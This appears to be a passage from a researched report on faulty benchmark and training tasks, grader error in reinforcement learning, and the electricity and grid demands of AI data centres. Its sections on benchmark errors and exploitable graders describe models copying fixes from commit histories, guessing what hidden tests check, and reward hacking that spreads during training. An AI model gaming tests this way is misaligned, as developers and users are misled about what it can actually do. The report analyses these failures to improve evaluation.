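OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes serious faults in many of the benchmark's 500 tasks, despite careful screening. OpenAI had chosen those tasks in 2024 from 1,699 in an older benchmark, after three engineers independently reviewed each one. For the later audit, it took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. In 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), the tests or the instruction made success extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very good programmer.

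In 49 of the tasks, the tests required a detail that the instruction did not mention. One task is to write a program that reads a certain kind of annotation in code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, so a model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One instruction describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs.

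The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. Choosing tasks this way also tends to miss tests that accept bad repairs. Those tests make a task easier, so o3 would usually have passed it and the engineers would not have looked at it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249, or 34%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could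 be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same detail.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous instructions or overly strict tests. This is close to OpenAI's result once lax tests, which accept incomplete repairs, are excluded from OpenAI's count. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and their total without those is about 25%. The agents named lax tests in only 4.1%.

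Models also passed many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It could do so by guessing a name that a test requires, by submitting a partial fix that a lax test accepts, or by finding the original programmers' solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

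A model can also remember the solution from pretraining. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not in the instruction. The model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software added this parameter and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

These faults matter for training because developers build training tasks from the same kind of repair history. Developers, including DeepSeek, commonly check the tests by running them on the programmer's own repair. But programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, so their own repair will pass even if the tests would reject every other good repair. Developers can drop tasks that their model never solves, which removes many with overly strict tests. Tasks with lax tests are easier to solve, so they tend to remain.

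The audits show that a large share of tasks can be faulty even after several experts have reviewed them. They do not measure the error rate in any developer's training set. That rate could be higher, since developers have far more training tasks and may check them less carefully than the tasks in a famous benchmark. It could also be lower, since developers may have better tools than the benchmark builders had in 2024.

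### Wrong answers to expert questions

Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors, even though their problems have definite answers. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed for Epoch AI. When experts reviewed a random sample again, they found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The original estimate for the whole set was 7%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

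The sixfold rise is striking, even though some of the 135 corrections may have been minor. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so probably few human reviewers have solved one from scratch. Models that can solve many of the problems give reviewers an independent answer to compare with the answer key.

The selection rule for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 academics and other experts, favours questions with wrong answer keys. A question could generally enter only if leading models failed it, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on the exam by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The organisers offered prizes of $500 to $5,000 for the best 550 questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 succeeded.

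A question with a wrong reference answer passes such a test almost automatically, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of those stumped the models, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. The human review that followed should have removed some of them, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

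The organisers later had students from leading American universities work through samples of 200 questions. After two rounds and many corrections, they estimated that experts would disagree with the reference answer 15.4% of the time. Outside auditors got a similar result for physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 questions that require several steps of reasoning, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. With a sample of that size, the true rate for such questions could be from about 10% to 25%.

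The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team passed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many revisions corrected only the worked explanation, which the grader does not use, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left unsettled is not the share with wrong reference answers.

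The change in scores better shows how many errors mattered. After the corrections, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 percentage points on the whole exam and 29.9 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation for the other six models gives 24–29%. These shares are still higher than those the other audits found. The team used models' answers as evidence when it checked and repaired questions, which may have led it to decide some doubtful cases in the models' favour and so raised their scores.

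Many of the errors were plain mistakes, however. One question was about a technique for speeding up a language model, in which a quick model drafts text and a slower one accepts or rejects each word. It asked what share of the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The reference answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that chips may round numbers differently in the two steps. The correct answer for the method itself is exactly 100%. RL on this question would have penalised models for answering correctly.

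### When reviewers disagree

Auditors often measure accuracy by how often two reviewers agree, but some agreement is luck. Suppose two reviewers each call 90% of tasks sound without looking at them. They will both say "sound" for about 81% of the tasks and "broken" for about 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

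If two reviewers who do read the tasks also call 90% of them sound, and agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. OpenAI reports that its engineers and agents overlapped in 74% of cases on what was wrong with a SWE-bench Pro task. That figure is not corrected for chance, and the engineers could choose several faults for one task, which made an overlap more likely.

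Even a high κ doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because they may make the same mistake. This is more likely if they see the reference answer before making up their minds. Having someone solve the task without seeing that answer, as the second accountant did with the invoice task, removes its influence.

Checking reference answers against a second solver's blind answers tends to overstate the error rate, because the second solver also makes mistakes. Suppose the reference answer and the second solver are each right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent and never match. They disagree on 19% of questions, although only 10% of the reference answers are wrong. Audits that count every objection therefore report higher error rates than audits that settle disputed cases first. On the biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers disputed about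 18% of the answers after full discussion. Counting every answer that even one expert disputed would have raised the figure to 25%.

Some disputes have no clear resolution. Zhai and colleagues left a question unsettled if, for example, experts still disagreed or the question depended on an unusual assumption. Among the questions that had not passed the first check, they could usually decide whether a mathematical answer was right, but they could not settle roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. Some contributors had also based questions on their own laboratory work, which a reviewer cannot look up.

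Developers can leave disputed questions out of training, but similar disputes are common in law, medicine and business, where developers most want new tasks. If they keep the disputed questions, the grader rewards answers that match one expert's opinion.

### How random errors weaken training

The effect of a mistake on training depends on its direction. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that a grader accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of correct attempts that it rejects. If the model's true pass rate is p, then:

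expected score = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

A correct attempt scores 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong attempt scores 1 with probability a. The learning signal is proportional to the gap between those probabilities, which is 1 − a − b. A perfect grader has a gap of 1. If a and b are both 10%, the gap is 0.8, so 80% of the learning signal remains.

More rollouts can make up for random grading errors, because the errors average out. For a task with a true pass rate of 50%, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many rollouts to get as clear a signal as an error-free grader would give. At a pass rate of 2%, it needs about eight times as many, because nearly all the attempts are failures and the grader still wrongly rewards a tenth of them.

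False positives do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a grader never rejects correct work but accepts 5% of wrong attempts. In 1,000 attempts at a task with a true pass rate of 2%, it rewards 20 correct attempts and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% of the rewarded attempts are correct. At a pass rate of 50%, it rewards 500 correct attempts and 25 wrong ones, so 95% are correct.

| True pass rate | Rewarded attempts that are correct, if the grader accepts 5% of wrong ones | The same, if it accepts 1% |
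|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 33% |

For 95% of rewarded attempts to be correct, the grader can accept up to 5.3% of wrong attempts when the pass rate is 50%, but only about 0.1% when the pass rate is 2%. GRPO's comparison within a group does not help, because it treats all attempts that score 1 as equally successful.

False negatives mostly waste computation. If a grader rejects half of the correct attempts and never accepts a wrong one, every attempt it rewards is correct, but there are half as many rewards. At a true pass rate of 2%, the chance that a group of 64 rollouts contains a rewarded attempt falls from 73% to 47%.

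A wrong reference answer is worse than a random false negative because it affects every attempt at the task. The grader rejects all correct answers, so b is 100%. If the model never gives the wrong answer in the key, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If 10% of its wrong attempts match the key, the gap is 1 − 0.1 − 1, or −0.1. Training then pushes the model away from the right answer, and using more rollouts makes it do so more reliably.

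Graders have to become more accurate as models improve, because developers keep moving to harder tasks. Those tasks are also harder for people to check, and selecting tasks that models fail tends to raise the share of tasks whose reference answers are wrong.

### Errors that a model can exploit

The false-positive rate, treated so far as fixed, depends on the model's behavior as well as the grader, so training can change it. An error does much more harm if the model can learn to trigger it.

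Suppose a model legitimately solves a coding task in 2% of attempts. In 1 attempt out of 1,000, it instead looks up the programmers' fix in the repository's history, which always earns the reward. An auditor who read 500 attempts would have a 61% chance of seeing no cheating. At this stage, cheats account for only about 5% of rewarded attempts.

Because cheating succeeds every time and honest work rarely does, each update makes cheating more likely. If each update multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5, cheating grows from 1 in 1,000 attempts to half of all attempts after about 17 updates. The measured pass rate is then about 51%, but the share of attempts in which the model fixes the bug has fallen from 2% to 1%.

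Reward hacking can be seen as a labelling error that becomes more common during training. More rollouts average out random errors, but they also give the model more chances to find an exploit. A cheat that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of appearing in 64 rollouts and is almost certain to appear in 10,000.

This helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking. It also means lax tests are probably more harmful in training, where they can teach the model to submit incomplete work, than in a benchmark, where they add a few undeserved points to a score.

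### Experiments with wrong and random scores

Experiments in 2025 at first seemed to show that errors hardly matter. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the scores while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on mathematics. With a and b both at 40%, only 20% of the signal remains. The model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when all the scores were right.

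This result fits the formula better than it may seem. The reversals were random, so the model could not exploit them, and correct attempts still scored higher on average. With repeated training, a model can learn from this weak signal. The rise from 5% to 72% in one run also suggests that the model already had much of the skill and needed little guidance to use it.

*Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025), is harder to reconcile with the formula. The team scored attempts at random, which left no gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematical problems, compared with 29.1 points with correct scores. It gained 24.1 points when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

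The team's explanation is that training made Qwen2.5-Math use an already helpful approach more often, without any information about which answers were right. The model often works through a problem by writing computer code, even though it cannot run the code, and its answers are more accurate when it does this. During training, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with meaningless scores. The team traced the effect of random scores to the training method's limit on each update, which on balance favours text the model was already likely to write.

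Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test before. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It never did so on a benchmark released after the model. The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training on these problems produced steady improvement only when the scores were accurate, not when they were noisy or incorrect.

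Both explanations may be partly right. Under either one, the model already had the answer or the skill, so it had little left to learn from the scores. Developers buy new environments to teach models work that the models cannot yet do reliably, and the experiments do not imply that a developer can do this with bad graders. The experiments also give a reason to distrust any training result tested on only one family of models.

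Fine-tuning experiments have compared small, selected datasets with large, mixed ones. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions with worked solutions and chose 1,000 of them for quality, difficulty and variety. After training on those 1,000, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 15 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same model solved 16 when trained on all 59,000 instead, and 11 when trained on 1,000 chosen at random. Training took 7 GPU-hours on the selected set and 394 on the full set.

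Careful selection therefore replaced much of the data and computation, although a test of 30 problems is too small to distinguish a score of 15 from 16. The result is weaker evidence about wrong labels, because the team also chose questions for difficulty and variety. A study that isolates the effect of accuracy would need to keep the tasks the same and change only the share of errors. It would also need hard tasks that are new to the model, and a model large enough to find weaknesses in the grader.

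### What better checking costs

Human review is expensive because one reviewer is seldom enough. OpenAI's first check of SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews to produce 500 tasks, many of which later turned out to be faulty. The engineers' audit of SWE-bench Pro took about 1,430 reviews of 286 tasks, or about five per task. OpenAI does not give the cost. If each review took an hour and cost $100, five reviews would add $500 to the cost of a task that sells for $200 to $2,000.

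Whether review is worth $500 per task depends partly on the cost of training. Mechanize estimated that a developer spends $2,400 on computation for each task. If 30% of tasks are broken and training on them is useless, the waste averages $720 per task, which is more than the cost of review. If computation costs $1,000 per task, the top of Redwood Research's range, the waste is only $300, so reviewing every task would cost more than it saves. The developer could still save money by running an automated filter first and reviewing only the tasks it flags. OpenAI's filter flagged 39% of SWE-bench Pro, and at that rate review would cost an average of $196 per task. These calculations assume that reviewers find every fault, and they leave out the bad habits that models can learn from lax tests.

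Models can do more of this checking than before. OpenAI's agents read the surrounding code, ran the tests and investigated why attempts failed, which helped them tell reasonable ambiguity from a missing requirement. Zhai and colleagues found that models tended to be confident in answers that a faulty key marked as wrong, so a developer can send a question to an expert when a model confidently contradicts the key. This works less well for lax tests, because they pass flawed work that the model also rates as good. OpenAI's agents were weakest at finding lax tests, reporting fewer than half as many as the engineers did.

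A developer who finds a faulty task has to repair it or discard it. Epoch AI repaired 135 faulty problems in FrontierMath and removed only 12, which is unsurprising given how long each problem takes an expert to write. Zhai and colleagues had two teams of experts propose repairs independently before a third group chose between them. A generated task that cost less than a dollar isn't worth that much work, and the developer can make another.

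Some tasks have no grader that is reliable enough for RL. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said fine-tuning is more practical for these tasks, because a developer can choose a single good attempt and train on that. Someone still has to recognise a good attempt, but only once for each example, whereas an RL grader has to score every rollout of a model that may be learning to exploit its errors.

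## How much electricity AI training and use require

Pretraining, RL and answering customers all use electricity, and the amount depends mainly on how many chips are running.

### From chips to megawatts

A data centre's peak power demand is:

power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

Nvidia's H100, the chip used for many models of 2024 and 2025, draws up to 700 watts (W). Epoch AI's August 2024 study of the limits on training runs put the total at 1,700 W per H100, about 2.4 times the chip's own maximum, after including supporting processors, network equipment, cooling and power distribution within the building. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, so the run needed 16,000 × 1,700 W, or about 27 megawatts (MW, millions of watts). A 1 gigawatt (GW, billion watts) site could power about 590,000 H100s, enough for about 37 such runs at once.

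The formula can be roughly checked against a larger cluster. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. The formula gives 170 MW for this cluster. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American electricity research institute EPRI with forecasts from Epoch AI, puts the actual peak capacity at around 150 MW.

Newer chips each need more power. OpenAI's plan for a 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, included 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which works out to 3,000 W per chip, including overhead. At that rate, 1 GW powers about 330,000 chips, though each does much more computation than an H100.

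Two sites described as "1 GW" may differ in size because the figure can refer to either computing load or total load. Computing load is the power drawn by servers and network equipment, while total load also includes cooling and power distribution. Total load is about 1.2 times computing load at an AI data centre and 1.5 times at other data centres. An AI data centre with 1 GW of computing load therefore needs about 1.2 GW of supply.

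Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. The Llama run would have used 47 gigawatt-hours if it had drawn its full 27 MW for all 72 days. A site's grid connection has to be large enough for its peak power, even if the site seldom reaches that peak. Dominion, the main electricity supplier in Northern Virginia, has said that the data centres it supplies use 60% of their capacity on average, and experts Epoch AI consulted estimated 40–50%.

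### Training and serving customers

A large pretraining run needs a lot of power for months, usually at one site, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. EPRI reports that developers have synchronised training across data centres 15–50 miles apart, which reduces the need to supply all the power at one site. Serving customers is easier to spread across sites, since one person's answer doesn't depend on another's. RL falls in between, because part of the work, generating rollouts, is much the same as answering customers.

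OpenAI and Google have reported using similar amounts of power for training models and for serving them to users, according to EPRI. An estimated 60% of Anthropic's computing budget went to research and training in 2025. Reasoning models may shift the balance towards serving because they give longer answers. A developer's total electricity demand can therefore keep growing even if its largest training run does not.

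### A training run in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2030 would take about 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B. It expected power to grow far less, for three reasons. Chips had been improving their computation per watt by a factor of 1.28 a year, which would make them about four times as efficient by 2030. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which take about half the energy to process. Training runs would also last three times as long, which spreads the same work over more days. So:

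5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

The 2030 run would need roughly 6 GW, about 200 times the power of the Llama run. The first two savings reduce both energy and power, but a longer run lowers only the peak power. Energy use would therefore grow 625-fold, to about 30 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours).

EPRI expected the largest training runs to need 1–2 GW in 2028 and more than 4 GW in 2030. It assumed that efficiency, including the gain from lower precision, would improve by 33–52% a year and that runs would lengthen by 10–20% a year. The table shows how these ranges change the 2024 calculation over six years.

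| Assumptions | Gain in efficiency | Gain from longer runs | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 8 times | 3 times | 6 GW |
| EPRI's fastest improvements | 12.3 times | 3 times | 4 GW |
| EPRI's slowest improvements | 5.5 times | 1.8 times | 14 GW |

Electricity requirements depend heavily on the length of training runs, which probably can't keep growing as it has. The longest runs already exceed 100 days. A developer that trains a model for a year has to wait that long to use better methods, and competitors may release stronger models in the meantime.

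Extrapolating from past growth gives a similar range. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, about a seventh of what Colossus needed for Grok 3. From 2018 to 2025, the peak power of the largest runs grew 2.2-fold a year. If runs of 100–150 MW in 2025 kept growing at that rate, they would reach 5–8 GW in 2030. But EPRI notes that a single cluster could then cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers may decide that a run of that size isn't worth the money.

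### What efficiency gains do to demand

If chips become 40% more efficient in a year, the same computation takes 29% less power. But training computation has been growing 4.2-fold a year, so the largest run would still need three times as much power as the year before if it took the same amount of time.

Improving data-centre buildings would save little more electricity. At an AI data centre whose total load is 1.2 times its computing load, eliminating all the power used for cooling and distribution would give a one-time saving of a sixth. Most future savings therefore have to come from more efficient chips or from methods that need less computation.

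Where power is scarce, a developer is likely to use an efficiency gain to do more computation. Replacing the chips at a full 1 GW site with ones that are 40% more efficient gives 40% more computation and leaves peak demand unchanged. Cheaper computation can also make new uses affordable. In early 2025, DeepSeek drew attention for training models with about a tenth of the computation that similar American models had taken, and some people expected demand for computation to weaken. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% that year. A large efficiency gain is therefore compatible with rapid growth in electricity use, but these figures don't show that the gain caused the growth, which might have been even faster without it.

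### A small share of world supply

The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its latest long-term forecast, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the world's data centres of all kinds have a capacity of about 120 GW, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double to 1,000 TWh a year by 2030.

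A doubling to 1,000 TWh a year implies that data centres now use about 500 TWh, or 57 GW on average. That is just under half their capacity, which fits the estimates for American data centres.

World electricity consumption was 28,200 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects it to reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share would therefore rise from about 1.8% to 3%, and they would account for roughly 9% of the growth in world consumption. The 6 GW training run would take only about 0.5% of the United States' 1,200 GW of generating capacity, or 1.3% of the power that its plants produced on average in 2023.

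### A large share in a few places

Nearly 80% of data-centre capacity is in China, the European Union and the United States, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026). Razzouk's *Global 2025 power demand rose as EV, data centers grew, IEA says* (2026) reports that data centres accounted for around half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025.

Within those countries, data centres are clustered. Nearly 300 of them in Northern Virginia had a combined peak capacity of about 5 GW in 2024. A single 6 GW training site would need more power than all of them. Other industries have little experience with such loads. Even an aluminium smelter, one of the kinds of factory that use the most electricity, seldom needs much more than 1 GW. Even the 150 MW at Colossus amounted to 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand.

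The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large sites designed for AI. It estimates that their combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and expects it to reach about 50 GW when the sites are complete. That would raise the average capacity per site from about 180 MW to 540 MW. Some sites will be much larger, such as Meta's in Louisiana, which is planned for more than 2 GW. A 6 GW training run in September 2026 would have used more than a third of the 93 sites' combined capacity.

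The 17 GW figure is an inference about how much power the sites could use, so it does not show how many chips were running. It is also hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier count. In April, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported that capacity at such sites had more than tripled in 18 months. From under 2 GW, that suggests perhaps 6 GW by the spring. Either capacity then nearly tripled in about half a year, or the agency changed which sites it counts or how it estimates their capacity.

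Even so, American AI capacity is probably growing faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024. Epoch projected about 30 GW by 2030, of which one company might devote 8 GW to a single training run. A year later, EPRI's report projected more than 50 GW by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. Some of the 93 sites are in other countries, but 17 GW by September 2026 fits the higher projection better.

### How far proposals overstate demand

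Planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than local grids can now supply at their peak. The IEA warns that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Proposing a data centre costs much less than building one, and developers have a reason to apply early because they can wait years for a grid connection.

The 140 data centres proposed in the United Kingdom could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. If they were all built by 2030, the UK alone would have over 40% of the capacity that the IEA expects the world to add. In the United States, planned gas plants to supply data centres, mostly on site, came to about 180 GW in August 2026, 1.5 times the expected worldwide addition. A forecast that counts every proposal would therefore be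 far too high, but these comparisons don't give the share that won't be built, because some proposals may be for after 2030 and gas plants need spare capacity.

A second error is to assume that every data centre runs at full capacity. If the world's data centres drew their full 240 GW throughout 2030, they would use about 2,100 TWh, more than twice the IEA's forecast.

The better forecasts start from equipment that companies have bought or are likely to buy. Counting proposed data centres can overstate demand, because a developer can propose the same one in several places. The IEA bases its forecast mainly on worldwide server sales. EPRI compared estimates based on chip deliveries, technology companies' investment and data-centre records, and found broadly similar growth.

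These methods have a different weakness, because sales depend on supply as well as demand. IET reports that the IEA expects electricity use at AI data centres to triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA attributes this slowdown at least partly to limited supply. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), it kept its forecast close to the previous year's, despite rapid growth in AI, because of shortages in energy and technology supply chains. Its November forecast also allows for shortages of power equipment, memory chips and advanced chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished component. The 1,000 TWh is therefore an estimate of what data centres will be able to use given these shortages, and developers might use considerably more if they could get the power and chips in time.

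## Why the grid is slow to supply new data centres

Developers can create a gigawatt of new data-centre demand in 12–18 months, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). PJM operates the largest American grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, and supplies the data centres of Northern Virginia. Power plants take much longer. American power projects completed in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to operating, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026).

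### A data centre's request for power

A developer that wants 500 MW for a new site in the United States applies to the local utility for interconnection, which is the study, approval and building work needed before a large user or power plant may connect. The steps are roughly the same on every major American grid, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

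Engineers first add the 500 MW to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload. The developer then learns what the upgrades would cost and can withdraw. If it goes ahead, the engineers work out how to connect the site itself and what that would add to the cost, and the developer can again choose to withdraw. The developer and the utility then sign a contract, and the utility orders equipment and starts building. Finally, the utility switches on the supply, known as energising, and may do so in stages as the site fills with chips.

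The contract must specify who pays if the data centre never opens or uses less power than planned. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes a standard contract that regulatory staff in Texas proposed in November 2026. The customer would pay the full cost of its connection equipment, a nonrefundable contribution to transmission equipment, and a minimum bill based on the peak demand it had reserved. In some circumstances, the grid operator could give part of the reserved capacity to someone else.

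Utilities often accept less risk than their customers. *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a utility that promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers earlier. The utility often owes no penalty. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50–60% of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules companies hope for. In Northern Virginia, the wait for power had reached as much as seven years by about early 2025, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the think tank CSIS.

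Utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably, so a power shortage can hold up new data centres without causing blackouts. A data centre has to wait for enough power or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

### A power plant's request

A new power plant goes through similar studies in a separate queue. Engineers check whether the lines can carry its output, and the developer may have to pay for upgrades. Works in Progress reports that the median wait for interconnection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Much of that time passes before the utility builds anything. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months.

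The two queues affect each other. A utility can promise a data centre power at all hours only if the region has enough generation, so the 500 MW may have to wait for plants that are still in the other queue. A change in one queue can also make a study in the other out of date. For example, a gas plant next to a planned data centre may need few new lines, because the data centre can use much of the plant's output. If the data centre withdraws, that output has to travel further, and the plant may need grid upgrades that its study didn't include.

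### Why the queues grow

Most American grid operators study requests to connect in the order they arrive. Regulators chose this rule in the early 2000s, when there was plenty of spare capacity, to stop utilities from favouring their own plants. Now that little spare capacity is left, a valuable project can wait years behind a less valuable one.

The rule also rewards developers for applying before they have a customer and applying in several places at once. According to Works in Progress, 72% of connection requests since 2000 were withdrawn. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the first study, when developers saw the cost of upgrades.

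A withdrawal can force the operator to repeat other studies. Suppose a line has room for 500 MW, and developers apply to connect plants of 400, 300 and 200 MW, in that order. The 400 MW plant fits, but the developer of the 300 MW plant has to pay for an upgrade that adds another 500 MW. The 200 MW plant then fits at no cost, because the operator assumes the upgrade will be built. If the 300 MW developer withdraws, the 200 MW developer has to pay for the upgrade instead. If the 400 MW developer withdraws as well, no upgrade is needed. In one extreme case, a repeated study raised the bill for a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had started operating.

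Developers are unsure what grid upgrades will cost them, which encourages them to make more speculative requests and lengthens the queue further. Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that the developer has land. They also study projects in groups that share the cost of upgrades, so one withdrawal has less effect on the other projects. PJM expects new requests to take one to two years under its group system.

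The queue of projects seeking to connect to the Texas grid is a poor guide to how much power the state will need. In October 2025, data centres seeking to connect to ERCOT, the operator that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity, totalled 143.5 GW. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, put all requests at 474 GW in August 2026. About 90% of the projects were data centres. Texas's record demand is a little over 90 GW. When ERCOT sorted projects for its first group study in September, it conditionally put 66 GW in the top tier and 128 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302 GW. Some of the excluded projects may still go ahead later.

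European grids have similar problems. Independent developers build power plants there too, and utilities have to connect them. Proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could need more power than the country uses at its peak, but the queue for grid connections probably contains many projects that nobody will build.

### Accredited capacity

A grid operator needs enough power at the worst moments, such as a freezing morning when several plants have broken down. It therefore plans with accredited capacity, the part of a plant's maximum output that the operator counts on when the system is most strained. PJM calculates this for each technology and updates it for each auction. The table combines PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* with the newer *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

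| Technology | Share counted, 2028/29 | Share counted, 2029/30 | Maximum output needed for 1 GW of accredited capacity, 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 10% | 7% | 14.3 GW |
| Four-hour batteries | 59% | 57% | 1.8 GW |
| Ten-hour batteries | 78% | 76% | 1.3 GW |
| Simple gas turbine | 67% | 59% | 1.7 GW |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 78% | 75% | 1.3 GW |
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% | 1.0 GW |

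Solar power gets a low capacity rating because PJM increasingly expects shortages on winter mornings around dawn, when panels produce almost nothing. Building more panels doesn't help, since they all produce power during about the same hours. A battery that can supply 1 GW for four hours can supply only 0.5 GW throughout an eight-hour shortage. As operators add such batteries, short shortages disappear and the remaining risk comes from longer ones, so each additional battery gets a lower rating. Gas plants lose part of their rating because winter storms can interrupt their fuel supply.

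These ratings measure how much a source helps during a shortage. Solar panels can still produce a lot of cheap electricity over a year, but a data centre needs another source at dawn in January. Other grid operators use different methods, and in some congested parts of Texas, planners give additional solar capacity no credit.

CSIS applied an earlier set of PJM's ratings to the whole country, which gives only a rough estimate because the ratings don't fit every region. Maximum output had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but accredited capacity had stayed flat or possibly fallen as wind and solar replaced coal. The lack of growth in accredited capacity did little harm while demand was also flat, but it left little spare capacity for data centres.

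### PJM's shortfall

The reserve margin is the capacity a grid has above its forecast peak demand. PJM aims for 20%, which should limit shortages to about one day in ten years. The capacity left for new users is:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserve

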